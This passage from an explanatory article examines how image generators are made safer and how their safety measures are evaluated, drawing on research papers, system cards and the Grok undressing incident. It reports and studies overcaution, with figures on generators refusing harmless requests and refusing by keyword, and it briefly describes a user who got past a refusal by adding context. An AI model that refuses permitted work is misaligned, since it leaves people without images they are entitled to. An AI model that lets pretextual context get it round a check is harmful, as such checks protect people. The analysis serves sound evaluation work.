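where $c$ is now the request, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a picture, $p_0$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ sets how much a change in probability counts, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the result is 0.69. If the model makes the safe picture twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, the result falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$. Diffusion models can't easily compute these probabilities, so developers use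 the errors in the predicted noise instead.

The formula doesn't correct wrong labels, so a biased detector can strongly bias the generator. A team might use LAION's detector to pick the unsafe pictures from a pool that includes 10,000 harmless pictures of women and 10,000 of men. At the rates Leu and colleagues measured on the GCC photographs, the detector would wrongly pick about 1,850 pictures of women and 66 of men. Women would then appear in about 97 percent of the harmless pictures labelled unsafe. If the team paired the flagged pictures with random unflagged ones, the model could learn to avoid drawing women. Pairing a nude picture with a clothed one of the same woman would largely prevent this. This example is an inference from the detector's error rates, since Leu and colleagues didn't train a generator.

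### What a fall in detections measures

Yang and colleagues measure success by how often NudeNet, the detector that lists body parts, still flags a picture. They gave FLUX.1-dev 854 sexual prompts from I2P, a widely used set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

| NudeNet result | Original model | With UVR |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures flagged | 207 | 40 |
| Buttocks | 69 | 3 |
| Breasts | 155 | 38 |
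| Genitalia | 0 | 0 |

NudeNet found no genitalia even before the intervention, so the improvement came entirely from fewer detections of breasts and buttocks. On 1,039 prompts written to get around safeguards, detections of genitalia fell from 4 to 1 and detections of breasts from 347 to 81.

The Safe Latent Diffusion paper, which introduced an earlier steering method, used NudeNet more narrowly, counting only exposed genitalia and letting other provocative pictures pass. By that rule, NudeNet would have flagged none of the pictures FLUX.1-dev made for the 854 prompts. The paper also rejected Stable Diffusion's own safety checker as a measure because of its high false positive rate, though it considered the checker suitable for warning users.

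Many papers go the other way and count armpits, bellies and feet as nudity, among them *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) and *Forget-It-All* (2026). *ScaleErasure* (2026) publishes the count for each body part on I2P, which shows how much this matters:

| Body part | Original model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 711 | 135 |
| Female breasts | 283 | 33 |
| Buttocks and male breasts | 45 | 11 |
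| Genitalia | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1,042 | 182 |

Two-thirds of the improvement came from armpits, bellies and feet, which a swimmer may show. The number of genitalia stayed at three, which is too few to judge by. Not all the prompts call for nudity either. For Chen and colleagues' study, experts labelled one Stable Diffusion picture for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and found nudity in only 15.5 percent of the pictures.

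Chen and colleagues propose a more informative measure, the genital ratio difference. It is the percentage fall in detected genitalia minus the percentage fall in other detected body parts, so a method scores high if it removes genitalia but leaves other body parts. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate it for several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn cut detections of genitalia from 32 to 3 (91 percent) and of all other parts from 786 to 21 (97 percent), for a score of about −7 points, compared with about +2 for ESD. With AdvUnlearn, detections of bare feet fell from 81 to 2.

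An earlier version of Chen and colleagues' study, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), reports that Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting scored best on this measure and SalUn scored worst. It attributes SalUn's score to the unsafe pictures used in training, which led the model to associate the entire human body with nudity.

Some of the remaining detections are false positives. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that male torsos, clothed people, armour and puppets can trigger NudeNet, so its main results count only recognisable explicit anatomy. A team that tuned a model until NudeNet found nothing might have to suppress armour as well. Replacing NudeNet with a language model doesn't necessarily help. In a sample verdict from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*,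 an AI judge classifies a white statue of a nude woman as a violation of a nudity policy.

NudeNet counts also depend on the threshold. *VisualErase* uses 0.45, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses 0.5 and *Uni-AdaVD* uses 0.6, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

Even a perfect body-part detector would leave the main problem unsolved. Suppose we test three models on 100 requests for pornography and 100 requests for images of nursing mothers and breast examinations, where every request calls for a visible breast.

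| Model | Flagged, pornographic requests | Flagged, nursing and medical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 |
| Avoids only pornography | 0 | 100 |
| Can't draw a bare breast | 0 | 0 |

A test with only the pornographic requests gives the second and third models the same score. A test that adds both columns together ranks the third model first, even though it fails every request for a nursing mother or a patient. Counting bellies and armpits as nudity causes the same problem for pictures of swimmers. To tell the models apart, researchers have to count a visible breast as a failure when the request is pornographic and as a success when it is for a nursing mother or a patient.

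Some papers present showing less skin as an achievement. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) says that its stronger setting produces "the most conservative images". That setting cut the number of exposed regions from 1,234 to 180. Of the original 1,234, 330 were armpits. The setting also reduced general image quality.

### Harmless neighbours of a removed concept

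Developers usually check for side effects with ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 captions of everyday photographs and found that UVR changed how well the pictures matched their captions by at most 0.01 points. Amara and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of check misses most of the damage. They removed the concept "cat" from Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to judge whether the model could still draw other things.

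| Removal method | Cats | Tigers | Panthers | Hot-air balloons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 94% | 42% | 100% |
| MACE | 7% | 86% | 45% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 27% | 15% | 100% |

Receler removed cats most thoroughly, but it also failed to draw most of the tigers, though it still drew every balloon. Across ten removed animals, success at drawing similar animals fell from 85 percent to between 64 and 66 percent for four of the methods. UCE kept 83 percent but still drew the removed animal 42 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Receler. When 11 people compared pictures of similar, unremoved concepts from before and after UCE, they tended to prefer the ones from before.

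Amara and colleagues also tested some sensitive concepts with harmless neighbours. They paired nudity with the Venus de Milo, bikinis with gymnastics clothes, and blood with veins. Unfortunately, they report these only as a combined score,

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{r}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the success rates at removing the concept and its synonyms, and $r$ is the success rate at still drawing the neighbour. For the group that includes nudity and bikinis, Receler's $H$ was 0.56. If removal was perfect, $r$ would be only 0.30, but the same score is possible with $r$ equal to 1 and weak removal. So we can't tell how well the model still drew the statue.

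Erasing everyday objects also damages neighbouring concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about 79 kinds of object in different sizes, colours and materials. Success on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent, with the largest drops for the closest neighbours. After "blue couch" was removed by any of the six methods, the model could no longer draw a blue chair. The methods also removed too little, as models still drew a red bird after "bird" was erased.

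A third study, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), is partly by the team that audited the three NSFW detectors. It tested five concept-removal methods on 206 concepts, including seven NSFW categories. Most methods damaged concepts similar to the removed one more than random ones. The study also compared pictures for neutral requests such as "a person" with pictures for requests that specified a woman or a man. Removal shifted the neutral pictures towards men and, in a similar test, towards white people, to varying degrees. These results cover removed objects, celebrities and logos as well as NSFW content, so they don't show that removing nudity in particular makes women rarer.

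By analogy with cats and tigers, it is reasonable to infer that removing nudity should damage pictures of nursing mothers more than pictures of landscapes, but none of these three studies reports separate results for nursing mothers, swimmers or patients. The losses also don't show that a detector's mistakes pass into a generator, because methods such as ESD and UCE need only text. To measure that transfer, researchers could train two copies of one generator on the same pictures, labelled by two detectors with different error rates, and compare what each copy can draw. OpenAI ran a similar test on filtered and unfiltered copies of GLIDE, but it concerned data filtering.

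One remedy is to give the method a list of related concepts to protect. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat", they put tigers, panthers and other similar animals on such a list. Pictures of those animals improved, though some distortions remained, and as the list grew, the generator began to produce cats again. A developer who removes nudity but protects breastfeeding, swimming and medical pictures may therefore have to accept that the generator will still produce some nudity.

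### Rewards that favour bare skin

Developers also train generators to make pictures that people like, using reward models that predict human preferences. This can make nudity more likely, counteracting the training against a harm detector. Generators already tend to draw women with more skin showing. Doh and colleagues saw this in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, whether the prompt asked for someone happy, intelligent or trustworthy.

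Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what happens when a program optimises a picture for such a reward. They kept the generator $G$ and the prompt $p$ fixed and searched for the starting noise $\varepsilon$ that gave the highest reward $R$:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\bigl(G(\varepsilon, p), p\bigr)$$

Of the rewards compared, PickScore increased both flags and visible skin the most across three generators, and it affected pictures of women more than those of men. With one generator, PixArt-α, the NSFW rate rose by 25 points. Some optimised pictures showed women undressed or in sexualised poses that the prompt hadn't requested. The experiment measured the scoring model's effect on pictures without changing the generator's weights. Fine-tuning the weights with the same reward could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

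Other rewards changed the apparent race or gender of people in the pictures. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, more than 80 percent of the pictures that had shown Black people were classified by software as showing white people. ImageReward also turned more than 39 percent of the pictures of women into pictures of apparent men. The software relied on CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the two may share some errors.

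A developer might hope to cancel out the sexualisation by subtracting a harm detector's score $C$ from the preference reward, giving $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety. A biased detector can spoil this. Take three possible pictures for the request "a person holding a phone", with invented scores:

| Picture | Preference reward | Harm score | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total, $\lambda = 2$ |
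|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in underwear | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Woman in a coat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Man in a coat | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The image of the woman in underwear has the highest total when $\lambda$ is low, and the image of the man does when $\lambda$ is high. The image of the woman in the coat doesn't have the highest total at any $\lambda$, because the detector gives her a higher harm score than the man for the same clothes. If it scored both coat images at 0.05, hers would have the highest total at $\lambda = 2$, with 0.50.

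## Blocking requests and finished images

A retrained generator can still draw some forbidden pictures, so companies also check users' requests and the finished pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), like the later card for Images 2.5, describes checks on the request, on the text and uploaded pictures that go into the generator, and on the finished picture.

A teacher might ask for a diagram of how to check a breast for lumps and upload an old worksheet as a layout guide. The request check might flag the word "breast", the input check might flag the drawing on the worksheet, and the output check might flag a nipple in the new diagram. The teacher gets the diagram only if all three checks pass.

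### How false blocks add up

If the three checks wrongly block shares $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)(1-f_3)$$

With invented rates of 2, 1 and 3 percent, this comes to 5.9 percent, almost the sum of the three. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the teacher's diagram could trigger all three checks for the same reason. If the checks' mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the total would be only 3 percent. The true figure for these rates is probably between 3 and 5.9 percent.

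People also edit pictures in several rounds, and each round has to pass the checks again. With a false-block rate of 5.9 percent per round, a user who makes ten edits would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false block. This assumes that the rounds are independent, which is even less likely here because the subject stays the same. A few people whose subjects tend to trigger the checks would probably be wrongly blocked repeatedly, while most people would never be.

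### What OpenAI measured in 2026

Image generators use several layers of checks because a harmful picture then has to get past every one. To measure how well its checks work, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, had an AI grader judge each result ten times, and took the consensus. It then counted how many of the forbidden images its checks would have caught. ChatGPT can draw in an instant mode or in a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before drawing.

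| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

The two checks' errors on forbidden images were close to independent. If they had been fully independent, 2.9 percent of those images would have passed both checks in instant mode and 12.1 percent in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9 and 12.5 percent. This supports using both checks. It is only weak evidence that false blocks accumulate nearly as fast as the formula predicts, because the checks' mistakes on harmless requests could overlap much more.

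The checks had a lower catch rate in thinking mode, but the forbidden images they missed made up about the same share of all images generated, 0.8 percent compared with 0.9 percent in instant mode. In thinking mode, the model often turns a harmful request into an acceptable picture, so there are fewer forbidden images to catch.

The card does not give the rate at which harmless requests were wrongly blocked. Its summary measure, "safe output", was above 99 percent in both modes, but it counts an image as safe if the image follows the rules or a check catches it, so a system that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The grader found no violation in 2,427 of the instant-mode images, and OpenAI could have reported how many of those its checks would have blocked. That figure would still have been a poor guide to ordinary use, because every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden picture.

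OpenAI's card for the next version, Images 2.5, has the same gap. It divides the outcomes of adversarial prompts into safe pictures, blocks, and unsafe pictures that reached the user, and marks a higher share of blocks as better. The results differ by subject. For sexual prompts, one of the two new models produced a safe picture 10.4 percent of the time and the system blocked 89.1 percent. For hateful prompts, 87.7 percent ended in a safe picture and the system blocked 11.9 percent. If harmless but borderline requests follow the same pattern, people who ask for a picture of a nursing mother will be refused more often than people who ask for one about racism, but OpenAI didn't test this.

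### The rate OpenAI published in 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) had reported over-refusal for the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025. The system checked inputs and finished pictures, and the chat model could also refuse to start the generator. OpenAI tested the system on three sets of prompts, with and without the chat model's refusals. Each cell gives the rate without those refusals, then with them.

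| Test prompts | Unsafe pictures | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% / 2.9% | 5.9% / 14.4% |
| Written by software for the same purpose | 3.1% / 2.5% | 10.1% / 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% / 6.8% | 0.4% / 0.7% |

*Fun with GPT-4o image generation*, a blog post about the release, calls the chat refusals "a bad deal" because they prevented few unsafe pictures and raised false refusals from 6 to 14 percent. That is a fair reading of the outside testers' results. The extra false refusals were mostly on prompts about violent, abusive or hateful images, where the rate rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. On erotic content, it rose only from 8.8 to 11.6 percent.

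On the prompts based on real use, however, unsafe pictures fell by 0.3 points and false refusals rose by 0.3 points, which looks like a much more reasonable trade-off. Which result matters more depends on who the users are. Testers write prompts close to the limit of what the rules allow, and a sexual health charity or a war historian may write similar prompts every day.

A rate below 1 percent can still affect a lot of people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products. If the current system still refused 0.7 percent of allowed requests, and each request produced one image, that would be about 28 million false refusals a week. This is only a rough estimate of the scale, because the 0.7 percent rate comes from a system that OpenAI has since replaced.

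The 2025 card also reports errors for a detector of children in uploaded photographs. At launch, OpenAI didn't allow edits to lifelike pictures of children, so a classifier sorted uploads into lifelike children, lifelike adults and everything else. It recognised 97 percent of the 1,113 children in the test, but only 80 percent of the pictures it labelled as children showed one, which implies about 270 wrong labels. It recognised 78 percent of the 919 adults. The other roughly 200 could have been labelled as children, which would have stopped the edit, or as not lifelike. OpenAI tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children and acknowledged that it might misjudge young-looking adults. It didn't report whether those mistakes fell more often on women or on people with a particular skin tone.

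Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists "unjustified refusals" only as a change of −10.4 percent from an earlier model. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how many harmless requests the new model refuses. Gemini 3 Flash also isn't an image generator.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers outside the companies can measure over-refusal by sending a generator requests they know are harmless. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,600 such requests, built with the help of language models.

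They started with WildGuardMix, a collection of questions for testing language models, and selected harmless questions that a model might refuse. GPT-4o sorted these into nine risk categories. For seven categories, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the questions as requests for pictures and added variations. Gemini used a template to write new requests about violence and discrimination, because the existing questions about violence were too mild to provoke refusals and those about discrimination were too odd.

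Gemini then discarded any request it labeled harmful. When people checked samples of 100 per category, they agreed with more than 92 percent of its "harmless" labels in every category. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers gave each request to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept only those it refused often enough. One of the remaining requests was for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

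Because of this last step, refusal rates on OVERT are much higher than an ordinary user would see. A generator that refuses 30 percent of these requests might refuse very few requests for birthday cards.

Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini write harmful counterparts, 1,785 of which remained after filtering. They tested four generators, all past models, on these and on a sample of the harmless requests. They tested DALL-E 3 twice, once through the developer interface and once through ChatGPT. They counted a response to a harmful request as safe if the generator refused or drew something harmless.

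| Generator | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused, sexual category | Harmful requests refused, sexual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
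| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% | 36.5% | 100% |

The researchers set FLUX1.1 Pro to its lowest tolerance for unsafe content, so its usual refusal rate may have been lower.

The two versions of DALL-E 3 show how much the checks around the generator matter. Both used the same generator, but the ChatGPT version refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as the other. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy for ChatGPT because it serves the general public.

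Some refusals seem to have depended on particular words rather than on what the picture would show. In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless requests and 67 percent of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1 Pro also refused more of the harmless requests (72.5 percent) than of the harmful ones (58.4 percent). A request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling was refused, while its harmful counterpart, in which smugglers chart their routes on a map in a warehouse, was accepted.

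### How strong is the trade-off?

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly, and call this a fundamental trade-off. The figure seems to come from 20 points, one for each of the five systems in each of four broad risk groups, so it partly reflects differences between those groups. The correlation between the five systems' overall averages is only 0.7.

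DALL-E 3 for developers refused fewer harmless requests than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, and it also gave more safe responses to harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit this result to a language model that reads the request. The comparison is evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals, but five systems are too few to be conclusive.

In the sexual category, a little more strictness can come with twice as many false refusals. Imagen 3 refused every harmful request, and DALL-E 3 for developers refused all but 1.5 percent, but Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless requests as DALL-E 3. Stable Diffusion's checker made the fewest false refusals but let through five in six harmful requests.

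### Rewriting the request

A company can also rewrite a risky-looking request instead of refusing it. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite harmless requests in two categories. It added context, such as an educational purpose, or replaced a sensitive word with a milder one. People then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. The table gives refusal rates before and after rewriting.

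| Category | Rewrites that kept the meaning | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

The lower refusal rates exaggerate the benefit of rewriting, since a user gains little from a picture of something else. Before rewriting, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT accepted 63.5 percent of the harmless sexual requests. Afterwards it accepted 93 percent, but only 66.2 percent of the rewrites kept their meaning, so between 59 and 66 percent of the requests were both accepted and faithfully rewritten, which is no real improvement. For illegal activities, the same calculation shows a real gain, from 26 percent to between 41 and 44 percent. Rewriting only the requests a generator has already refused would do better in both cases, because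 the accepted ones would stay unchanged.

Adding context seems to distort requests less than swapping words. A reader commenting on *Fun with GPT-4o image generation* reported that the generator kept refusing to draw a hand touching a sword's blade until the reader mentioned medieval fencing manuals. But anyone can type such a phrase, just as anyone can write "breast cancer" on pornography, so a filter that accepts added context will also let through some requests from people who are lying.

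### Which subjects get refused?

Neither OVERT nor the three OpenAI cards described here report separate results for breastfeeding, anatomy, sport, religious scenes or named skin tones. OVERT's sexual category might include many requests about nursing mothers or none. Language models generated OVERT's requests, and Cheng and colleagues warn that these may follow fixed patterns and vary less than those people write.

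The evidence on religious images is limited. OVERT's discrimination category covers religious groups, and one example prompt describes a Buddhist monk who tries to walk through a brick wall and fails. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 34.5 percent of the harmless requests in that category, but we can infer little from this about how it would treat a request for a monk at prayer. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI lists "religious figures" and "religious satire" among the things that its checks should guard against. It groups them with fake pictures of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards. It doesn't explain which pictures of religious figures it allows, so a parish that wants a nativity scene for its newsletter can't learn from the card whether to expect a refusal.

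Developers have complained about blocked pictures of clothing, but there are few figures on how often this happens. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer says Google's generator had begun to block pictures of sleepwear and other everyday fashion. Another developer, who was building a virtual try-on tool for clothes, described a similar situation. Two complaints can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with the trouble commercial detectors have with swimsuits and underwear.

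Researchers could test these subjects fairly cheaply by writing pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as a mother breastfeeding or bottle-feeding a baby, or a swimmer with light or dark skin, and comparing how often a generator refuses each. They would need about 435 requests of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5 and 10 percent. Unlike an audit of photographs, this test needs no pictures of real people and no guesses about anyone's gender or skin tone.

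The researchers would also have to look at the pictures. OVERT counts a refusal only when the generator returns no image or a fully masked one. A generator that draws the nursing mother with a blanket over her chest would not be counted as refusing, even if the user asked for a guide to how a baby should latch on. ChatGPT's thinking mode already softens harmful requests in this way, and if it sometimes does the same to harmless ones, that won't show up in a count of refusals.

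### Grok and the case for strictness

Weak checks can allow a lot of harm in a few days. In late December 2025, X let its users edit any posted picture with one click, using Elon Musk's AI tool Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14.

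The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced in that period. An AI tool with an F1 of 0.95 classified 12,995 of them (65 percent) as sexualised. The researchers checked by hand the images that the tool had flagged as possible sexualised images of children, and confirmed 101. Because that number is small, the total among all 4.6 million images could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

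The label "sexualised" covers lifelike pictures of people in sexual poses or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. An ordinary picture of a swimmer would count, so 3 million is not an estimate of harmful images. The researchers didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell how many people had been undressed without their consent. Some of the examples are harmful under any definition, such as a picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head.

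Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images were abusive, that would be 300,000 in 11 days. Someone whose request is wrongly refused usually loses a few minutes and has to try again, but a woman whose neighbours have seen a fake picture of her undressed can't make them forget it. Under the formula for setting thresholds, a company should accept many false refusals to prevent one such picture.

This argument is strongest for edits to photographs of real people. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini doesn't harm anyone in the same way, and a check on the finished image can't reliably distinguish her from a real woman. A check on both the uploaded photograph and the request is more likely to work, because it can detect an instruction to remove a stranger's clothes. OpenAI describes such a combined check for Images 2.5. X could have blocked these edits from the start and still let people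 request pictures of swimmers, nursing mothers and marble statues.

Such a rule would still refuse some harmless requests. A shopper who uploads her own photograph to see herself in a swimsuit sends the generator the same kind of picture and nearly the same words as someone who wants to humiliate a classmate. Telling the two apart would require evidence that the person in the photograph had agreed, and neither the photograph nor the request contains it.
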